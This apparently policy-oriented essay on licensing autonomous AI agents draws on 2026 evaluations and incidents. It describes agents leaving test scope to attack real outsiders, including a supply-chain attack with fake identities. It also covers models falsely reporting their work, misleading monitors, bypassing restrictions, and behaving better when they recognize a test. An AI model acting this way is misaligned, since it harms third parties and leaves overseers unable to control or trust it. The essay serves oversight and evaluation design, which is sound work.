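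The tests compared two simulated networks. AISI ran seven models on them in a total of 122 runs, and in each run an agent had to solve a hacking challenge inside the simulation. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

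In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people use. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but thought that several of the attempts had only narrowly failed.

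None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. They didn't need to, because the connection they were permitted to use already let them reach other people's systems. If an applicant reported only that the sandbox had held, the report would be true but would omit that the agents could reach those outside systems.

Internet access includes several permissions that an operator can grant separately. If an agent needs access only to download tools, a gateway can allow the downloads and block it from opening accounts, sending messages or uploading files. The operator could also keep copies of the tools on its own servers and disconnect the agent from the internet completely. The operator also needs to separate agents from each other. In July one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used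 them.

### Limits on the tests themselves

When an authority demands tests of dangerous capabilities, someone has to run the system before anyone knows whether it is safe, often with its safeguards off. Such tests can go wrong inside a company. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems during its own evaluations because a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the internet.

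A deployment license alone would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they all happened during testing. The law therefore needs to set conditions for tests too. AISI's response to its own incident is a reasonable starting point. Its evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action while the test is running.

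AISI is also adding checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to go outside its scope. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also left their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Staying in scope when it could leave

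The July agents had a list of the networks they could attack, but according to OpenAI's account of the tests, nobody had told them what they were allowed to do with their internet access. AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models act outside their permitted scope under such conditions.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model takes on a difficult hacking challenge. The instructions list the networks it may attack, and the internet appears to be available by chance. In most scenarios, the model starts with notes like those an agent writes for itself during a long task, recording that every attempt so far has failed. Another AI model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times and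 recorded how far the model went, from researching an outsider to delivering malicious code.

Help Net Security reported that Astra reached the last stage in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never reached it. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behavior, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. Astra often noted signs that its surroundings were simulated, which may have made it more likely to attack. Souly and colleagues still counted the attacks as failures because the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real.

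Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to go out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to do so in early testing, Astra went fully out of scope in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs, or about 8 percent. An authority could easily require such a sentence, though it did not prevent every failure.

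Asking for permission was a weaker protection. Astra asked at least once in 82 percent of runs in these scenarios and always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission. An approval step is useful only if the system cannot go ahead until a person answers.

A clean record may also depend on a lack of skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in simulations of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, while Opus 5.5 mainly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5's record is thus closer to an inability claim, and OpenAI's later models attacked in 7 percent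 of runs (Sol) and 32 percent (Astra). Opus 5.5's record is more encouraging, but the newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. An authority should ask why a system stopped as well as how often, even though a model's written reasoning is not a fully reliable guide to the cause.

### Results with the safeguards off

AISI turned off the cyber classifiers in both studies, so neither measured a product the public could buy, which would include filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the model. Astra's 29.2 percent is how often the model alone went through with an attack in those scenarios. If the filters stopped nine in ten of the attacks, the rate would be about 3 percent, and if they stopped nearly all of them, it would be close to zero. An authority cannot tell from the study which rate is right, although Souly and colleagues thought it likely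 that the safeguards would have blocked much of the behavior.

Testing a system without its safeguards is still worthwhile, because safeguards can fail. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that the time AISI needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. But AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. An authority therefore needs test results showing both what harm the system could do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards work when skilled attackers try to defeat them.

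The tests also have to match the intended use. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings, while AISI found it more likely than Sol to attack outsiders during hacking challenges. Both findings can be correct because they cover different settings. A company that wants to sell Astra as an office assistant could rely mainly on OpenAI's result, but one that wants to sell it as a security agent would have to address AISI's.

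### Stopping the system in time

AISI ended all the July runs within an hour of its security alert, but the alert came on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began on July 25. Detection was slow because AISI relied on general network monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. An applicant should therefore report the time from the first forbidden action to the shutdown, rather than the time from the alert to the shutdown.

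The authority can then compare that time with how long the system takes to complete an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success in Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An operator that reviews its logs once a day would probably learn of such an attack after it was over, while one whose monitor raises an alarm at the first forbidden connection would have several hours to respond.

Monitors can miss things, especially if they rely on the agent's explanation of its actions. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the real people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the monitor Anthropic used to review such records would probably not have flagged reasoning of this kind, because the reasoning made the actions appear justified. A monitor that also compares the agent's connections with the list of permitted ones is harder to mislead.

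Shutting down the agent may not end the harm. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have kept spreading even after AISI turned every machine off. So the applicant should also state in the application who would trace and remove anything the system left on other people's computers.

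### A safety case for one agent

A safety case combines these claims for one stated use, so it must specify where and how people will use the system. For example, the imaginary security agent with the two unexplained probes might need the internet to download software updates.

The developer's top claim is that, when customers use the agent as the license allows, it will cause less than one serious intrusion into anyone else's computers every ten years. The developer then divides this claim into sub-claims and gives the evidence and the known doubts for each. The developer cannot claim that the agent is unable to break into computers, because finding ways into them is its job. The figures in this table are invented.

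| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside computers | A gateway allows downloads from 12 approved sites and blocks everything else; hired attackers failed to get past it in four weeks | The agent may be more skilled than the attackers; an approved site could have a flaw |
| It stays within the customer's network even if a way out exists | 500 simulated runs with a route left open; instructions that rule out anything not listed | Two real probes that nobody has explained; the agent may have recognized the simulation |
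| Staff can stop it before it does serious damage | In 40 drills, staff cut it off within 15 minutes of the first forbidden connection | Staff knew that drills would take place that month |
| The first three claims stay true after release | The developer repeats the tests after every change to the model, tools or gateway | A customer may add its own exceptions to the gateway |

The last step is to check whether the sub-claims, taken together, really support the top claim. Suppose that the agent tries to leave its scope in 8 percent of difficult tasks, about the rate that Astra showed under the clearer instructions. Suppose also that the gateway fails to block 1 attempt in 100, and that staff stop 9 in 10 of the attempts that get through. The chance of a successful intrusion is then:

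0.08 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00008 per difficult task

That is 1 in 12,500. If customers set the agent 50,000 difficult tasks a year, there would be about four intrusions a year, which over a decade is forty times what the top claim allows.

The calculation also assumes that the gateway and the staff fail independently. If the alarm depends on the gateway's own records, one configuration error could disable both the gateway and the alarm. The 0.1 would then become 1, and the expected number would rise to forty a year. The developer could run the alarm on separate equipment, or store the updates on its own servers and remove the internet connection. It could also ask for a license that covers only a few customers at first.

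In this case, the unexplained probes need not rule out a license. If the developer can show that the barriers would hold whatever the agent tried, the authority does not have to know why the agent probed those machines. The developer has a greater need to explain the probes when the evidence for the barriers is weaker.

### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want stronger evidence than testing can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of high-risk AI provide mathematical guarantees of safety. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything around it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, within the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation stays below a set limit.

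The security agent's gateway is an easy example. The world model would describe the connected computers and the rules that the gateway applies to each message. The specification would be that no message from the agent reaches a computer that isn't on the list. A proof covers every message the agent could send, including ones that no tester would think of, rather than just the thousands sent in a test. The authority could also check the proof by computer, without having to trust the developer.

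The main objection is that nobody has a model of the world adequate for such a proof. In the July supply-chain attack, one maintainer's decision determined whether the malicious code got in. To prove that an agent with open internet access could never do harm in this way, the verifier would need a model of how people respond to messages from strangers, and no such model is precise enough for a proof. A world model can allow for uncertainty by assuming that people might do anything. But under that assumption, an agent that can send messages could cause almost any outcome, so the verifier would have to reject the agent.

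Even a good model can differ from the equipment it describes. A proof that the intended network kept the AI models away from protected services could have been valid, and they would still have reached those services because someone had set up the real Zero Energy router differently.

Later progress has mostly made proofs easier to produce. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check. Proofs about software have taken a lot of labor. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system core of roughly 8,700 lines of code, met its specification, and the work took about 20 person-years. If AI systems can do most of that work, developers may be able to produce proofs for many more programs. This progress does much less to answer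 the main objection, because writing proofs faster does not give developers a model of how people behave.

A law that required a guarantee for everything an agent might do on the open internet would in effect ban such agents. A more realistic law would require proofs for the small programs that enforce an agent's limits, such as the gateway or the switch that cuts off its access. These programs have precise jobs and interact mostly with other computers. An inspector would still have to check at the customer's site that the installed gateway has the settings the proof assumes.

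## Showing that an AI system is responsible

Barriers can't remove all of a useful system's powers. The security agent in the earlier example has to look for ways into its customer's computers, so its developer also has to show that the agent will use this ability responsibly. "Responsible" has at least four meanings, and an examiner needs to know which one the applicant is claiming.

A locksmith can be responsible in four senses. She can understand why she should not open a stranger's door and be able to act on that reason. She is reliable if, year after year, she opens only her customers' doors. She is answerable if a licensing board can make her explain a job and judge her for it, and liable if she has to pay for a door she damages. A locksmith usually meets all four conditions. An AI system may meet some of them, but only a person or a company can meet the rest.

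| Meaning | Could a machine meet it? | What an examiner could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Understands reasons and acts on them | Perhaps, if behavior is what counts; philosophers disagree about whether it is | Whether its conduct changes correctly when the reasons change, as when a customer withdraws permission |
| Reliable in a role | Yes, for a stated job under stated conditions | How often it breaks the rules of the job, in tests and in use |
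| Answerable for its acts | Only in part: it can give an explanation, but blame and punishment mean little to it | Whether the explanation matches the logs, and which person has to defend what happened |
| Liable for the cost | Not unless the law allows it to own money | The company's assets, insurance and legal commitments |

An AI system can understand a rule and still break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulated hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets on the internet even though it frequently considered its scope in its written reasoning. In a subset of runs especially likely to produce such attacks, it considered scope every time. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it thought the action harmless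 or saw no explicit ban. An examiner who only asked Astra to explain the rules would have learned little about how it would act.

### Free will

Some philosophers think current agents already meet a condition for responsibility that sounds demanding. Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that agents built on language models can have "functional free will". Such an agent combines a language model with memory and components for planning and acting. It can set itself a goal, divide it into concrete plans and adjust those plans as it gets feedback.

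Martela's three conditions for free will are that the agent pursues goals, has genuine alternatives and controls its actions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied them to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both appear to meet all three.

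Martela draws on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that a system has free will, in a pragmatic sense that is useful for diagnosis, if people have good reason to explain its behavior by treating it as an agent that chooses between possible actions and controls what it does. This holds even if the underlying program is deterministic. Suppose the security agent finds one route blocked and tries another. An engineer could in principle explain this by tracing billions of calculations, but "it wants to get into the server" is a far more useful explanation, and it lets the engineer predict that the agent will probably try a third route.

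One objection is that this sets the standard too low. A chess program also pursues a goal and chooses among moves, but few people would hold it morally responsible for its moves. List can reply that free will is only one part of moral responsibility, and that a system might choose freely without understanding right and wrong.

An examiner could test the three conditions fairly easily, by changing the agent's goal or opening a new route and checking whether its plan changes. However, the result would not help much with the licensing decision, since the killer drone passes. Martela concludes that AI needs a moral compass. A system that meets his conditions is free enough that its conduct still needs to be examined.

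### Bryson on accountability

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, rejects the idea that machines can share responsibility with people. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, she calls robots that determine their own behavior "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She defines responsibility as a property that the moral agents of a society assign to one another to uphold that society. This implies that those agents are peers, and she argues that robots are not peers of people.

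Her argument applies even to intelligent machines. She sorts possible holders of rights and duties by whether they can know and carry out the law, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations meet both criteria. An AI system might know the law perfectly and still resemble a shell company, which can sign contracts but has nothing to lose. If a developer can restore the system from a backup, suspending or deleting it does it little harm.

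A defender of machine responsibility could reply that if societies assign responsibility, they could choose to assign it to machines. Bryson answers that people should avoid building AI toward which they would have obligations. She also argues that companies now often use AI to blur accountability, and that a law that held machines responsible would make this easier.

Bryson wants people to be able to hold powerful systems accountable rather than trust them. That requires tracing responsibility for what the systems do, and she values transparency because it helps people do so. To test this for the security agent, an examiner could choose one connection from last month's logs and ask the developer to identify the model version, the customer's instruction, the employee who granted access and the executive who approved the release. The developer fails if it takes three weeks to find the answers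 or names a committee that has been disbanded. Passing would show that someone can answer for an intrusion, but it would not make an intrusion less likely.

### The responsibility gap

Naming a responsible person may be unfair if that person could not have foreseen the harm, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, people can say in advance what a candle should do. Matthias argued that nobody can do this for a machine that learns, because its manufacturer and operator are in principle unable to predict its future behavior, and that they therefore cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional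 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies that society has handled automation before. When automatic elevators replaced human operators, nobody complained of a responsibility gap. Blame for an accident moved to the manufacturer for a faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. But an automatic elevator follows fixed instructions, and Matthias was concerned with machines that learn to do things their makers did not specify.

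A better reply is that a developer can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular act. The security agent's developer does not know which computer the agent will probe next, but it knows about two unexplained probes and will profit from releasing the agent anyway. It is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for deciding to release it. This seems to close most of the gap for a licensed system, because the license application records what the developer knew.

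An examiner should require a named executive to accept responsibility in writing before release, and should check that this person saw the test results and had the power to stop the release. This works less well if nobody had considered the kind of harm that occurs. Society may still decide that the company should pay, but it would be harder to say that anyone there had acted wrongly.

### Legal duties without legal personhood

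The law expects human agents to refuse some orders. An employee who commits fraud for an employer has personally broken the law, so the employer cannot avoid the law just by delegating the work. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in 2025 that AI agents should have a similar duty, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes their argument. Agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, developed on the assumption that agents must themselves obey the law. An AI agent without that duty could let the people it works for profit from harm to others. Under the proposal, developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their users. The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons, so they would not gain rights to property or free speech.

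This is the easiest of the four positions to turn into a test. The examiner orders the agent to do something illegal and records whether it refuses. Deciding what counts as illegal is harder. As *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, many laws depend on intent or on *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a crime usually requires, and these concepts do not apply straightforwardly to AI. An examiner can avoid much of this problem by testing outward acts, because it is easier to establish whether the security agent entered a computer without the owner's permission than whether it meant to.

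Obeying today's laws may also not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many trading agents together might learn to get around market manipulation rules written for human traders. A license can add conditions that general law lacks, such as a limit on how many computers one customer's agents may contact in an hour.

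### An examination of conduct

A practical examination could take from these positions what an examiner can observe, and leave aside whether the machine deserves praise or blame. For the security agent it might look like this:

| Required conduct | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its scope under pressure | Make the permitted route nearly impossible and leave a forbidden one open | It uses the forbidden route |
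| Reports its own errors | Break a tool halfway through the job, then compare the final report with the logs | It claims work it did not do, or leaves out a problem it knew about |
| Asks when its authority is unclear | Give it a password without saying whether it may use it | It uses the password before a person answers |
| Accepts correction | Block an action, or tell it to stop, when it has almost finished | It retries the action in another form |
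| Refuses unlawful orders | Have the customer tell it to enter a competitor's network | It begins the intrusion |

Each test also needs a version in which going ahead is correct. For example, the customer might own the second network and have signed a permission in one run, but not have signed it in the other. The agent should accept the first job and refuse the second, because refusing both would make it safe but useless, and accepting both would show that it has not understood the difference. The examiner should also record unnecessary requests for approval, because customers who receive fifty requests a day may soon approve them without reading.

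OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that tests of this kind are feasible. The company ran several of them on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Conduct in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an out-of-scope server during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
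| Followed improper instructions from other agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, with rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These tests are designed to find failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the first three without the other safeguards it uses in its products. It also cautions that a model with no failures in a test may still violate a restriction elsewhere.

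The hacking test is a good model for the first part of the examination. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and planted a second copy of the answer on a server that the model had no permission to attack. Taking that copy required real effort, but it was easier than solving the assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 percent of runs. An agent that gives up honestly in nearly every run has done well on this test, so the examiner must not score agents on how many problems they solve.

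An authority would also have to settle on one version of each test and one way of counting results before it could compare applicants. The card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs of AISI's supply-chain test of Astra, and 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The first rate, 12 percent, is well below the 29.2 percent in AISI's own study, probably because the test versions or the counting differed.

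#### Asking first

OpenAI's office tests put a model into realistic email, web browsing and sales applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol caused some unintended outcome in 18.8 percent of runs and made unauthorized transactions in 38 percent of the runs that tested for them. Adding a policy reduced these figures to 8 and 7.4 percent. Astra's overall rate was much lower to begin with and fell only from 3.4 to 3 percent, and its rate of leaking data did not improve. A written policy is therefore an easy and useful license condition, though it helped the better model less.

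Some failures are easier to see in individual cases. OpenAI also took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how Astra would have continued them. One user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the key. Another user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available on its connections to other services and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Nobody had forbidden these steps, and both made the work easier. An examiner should look closely at cases like the second, where one unapproved decision removes the need to ask for approval later.

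The company's own rules for its models also affect this part of the examination. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a recent revision. Under the new version, the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. But the revision also now lets users override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. That may be reasonable for someone working on their own files, but a security agent's side effects may fall on strangers, so its license could prohibit customers from turning the rule off.

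#### Honest reports and correction

A company cannot correct errors that it does not hear about, so false reports weaken every other protection. OpenAI gave the models coding tasks that it had selected to encourage dishonesty, then looked for false claims about completed actions or checks. Sol made such claims about four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the models needed to search for information but had no working search tool. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

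Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task that required labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, however, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or did not correct it. An examiner should therefore ask the system directly about a known error, because a system that admits a mistake when asked is much easier to supervise than one that defends it.

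Correction also has to come early enough to help. In an earlier simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol's work inside OpenAI, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. Sol could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking and began removing files. It stopped after the user objected, but it acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

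Different people may also give an agent conflicting orders. On the simulated message board in OpenAI's test, posts encouraged the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra used the board in 27 percent of runs and never followed those instructions, while Sol followed them in about half. So refusing an unlawful order partly depends on knowing who may give orders. An agent that obeys anyone who sounds official would fail this part of the examination even if it knew the criminal law thoroughly.

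The authority should set a separate minimum for each kind of conduct, so that a high score on one does not make up for failure on another. For example, if an agent keeps to its scope in 99 percent of tasks and reports the exceptions honestly, its operator has a chance to repair the damage. If the agent hides them, the operator may believe it always keeps to its scope.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

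In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision much like a license refusal except that the company made it itself. It had planned to release the model in October, as part of ChatGPT and Codex, for complex work with less human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

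Internal tests had found two main problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions, and sometimes used external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. By the examination's criteria, it did poorly on staying within scope, asking for instructions and reporting honestly.

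GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". The two results may have a common cause. A model that learns to persist when it meets an obstacle has to distinguish a fault it should work around from a restriction it should respect, and an access error can be either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it remained difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. This is a reason for authorities to be suspicious of an application that reports only how many tasks a system completes.

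OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not identify them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed OpenAI's standard or failed badly, or whether another company would have released it. Still, the decision shows that a developer can find this kind of problem before release and is sometimes willing to give up a planned launch because of it.

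OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 on November 17, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company's reason for holding back GPT-6.1 was that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user".

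The second of these problems persisted to some extent in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2 and not GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 might have been far more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1, or its omissions might have been less serious. To judge this, an authority would need results for all three models on the same tests.

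An authority would also have to set its standard before seeing the results, because a company that has spent months building a model has an interest in accepting a slightly worse score. "No worse than the previous model" is a poor standard too, because the previous model may have been unsafe and a series of small declines, each within the margin of error, could add up. A better rule would set a fixed maximum for false reports. If a model exceeded it, the applicant could propose safeguards, such as software that compares every report with the agent's logs and sends any mismatch to a person. The authority would then test the model and the software together.

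### Training and responsibility

A skeptic can object that good conduct in these tests is evidence of training, not responsibility. Training makes a model do more of what developers reward and less of what they penalize, so it may leave people's computers alone without caring about their owners. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes OpenAI's system card for making broad claims about a model's alignment based on counts of problems in everyday tasks.

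The objection matters in practice even to someone who does not care what machines feel. A locksmith who understands why she should not open strangers' doors will probably also refuse to copy a stranger's key, even if nobody mentioned keys in her training. A system that has only learned to avoid certain actions may behave well in the situations its training covered but badly in slightly different ones.

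The evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and warnings after it finished training the model, and it had not trained Astra on planted servers like those in the hacking test. Astra did much better than Sol on all three tests, so some of what it learned carried over to new situations. But while Astra never attacked the planted server, it did attack outsiders in AISI's similar simulations. If it had a general understanding that other people's computers are off limits, its behavior should have been more consistent. Evaluation awareness may explain part of the difference, since Astra often suspected that AISI's outsiders were simulated.

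The usual reply is that a license requires dependable conduct and a human who answers for it, not responsibility in the full moral sense. A guide dog's good conduct comes from training. People let it lead a blind person across a road because trainers have tested it in traffic and a person remains responsible for it, without asking whether it deserves moral credit. Human professionals also learn partly through reward and correction, so the fact that conduct comes from training does not by itself count against it.

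This reply is right, but it limits what the license can cover. A guide dog's training does not qualify it to herd sheep. If the evidence is only about conduct, the license should cover only work reasonably similar to the tests, and the agent should return unfamiliar cases to a person. An applicant seeking a license for open-ended work would need evidence that good conduct carries over to situations its developers did not anticipate. The authority could gather some of this evidence by writing new tests after training has finished and keeping them secret from the developer.

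The other half of the reply requires a human who can answer for the system. A person's responsibility may be only nominal, like that of a clinician whose name appears on thousands of prescriptions that an AI wrote. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks for serious misbehavior, or about one in 1,600. Someone who checked 200 tasks a day would see one such case every eight days on average, and would probably stop paying close attention long before the second. At a million tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 630 cases a day, more than any one person could investigate.

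The answerable person's main job should therefore be to decide what the agent may do, investigate the cases that monitoring software finds, and shut the agent down if there are too many. This requires access to the logs, enough staff, and the authority to stop a profitable service without first consulting the sales department. The examiner can interview this person and run a drill. If the person named in the application cannot explain what the agent did on a given day last week, or does not know how to turn it off, the applicant has not shown that anyone is responsible.

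## Testing a system that can recognize the test

An authority that licenses a system based on a test assumes that the system's behavior in the test predicts its behavior afterward. The authority watches the system perform a few hundred or a few thousand simulated tasks, then allows it to perform millions of real ones. If the system can tell simulated tasks from real ones and behaves differently as a result, a good result may show only how it behaves in tests.

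Car regulators have had this problem. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognized the official emissions test. The test is easy to recognize because the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and much less on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment.

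Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people behind it. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. The threat of a fraud charge will not prevent that, and there may be no line of code for an inspector to find. A model can also mistake real life for a test, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's July tests.

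### How much awareness changes behavior

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that nobody intended. They trained models including o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions fell from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that the researchers inserted or removed such remarks to see whether they affected behavior, and the rate of covert actions changed. The models behaved better when they recognized the test, so some of the improvement may have come from that recognition. OpenAI and Apollo also reported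 an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

Newer models notice more often that they are being tested, though the rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI found signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6 percent of its simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the figure was 41.1 percent, rising to 50.6 percent when the model reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that its low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. An applicant who cited how rarely Astra falsified labels would therefore be relying on a result that the testers discounted. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi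 K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1 percent. Newer models have since overtaken most of those, and a small experiment from November 2026 gives more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice describes the work as tentative.

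A short calculation shows what such a difference would do to an examination. If a model recognizes a share *a* of the tests, then:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model cheats in 7 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 34 percent when it does not. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the examiner will measure a cheating rate of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34 = 9.7 percent. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real tasks, it will cheat customers in about 33 percent of them. Running ten thousand more tests would not reveal this higher rate, because it would only make the estimate of 9.7 percent more precise.

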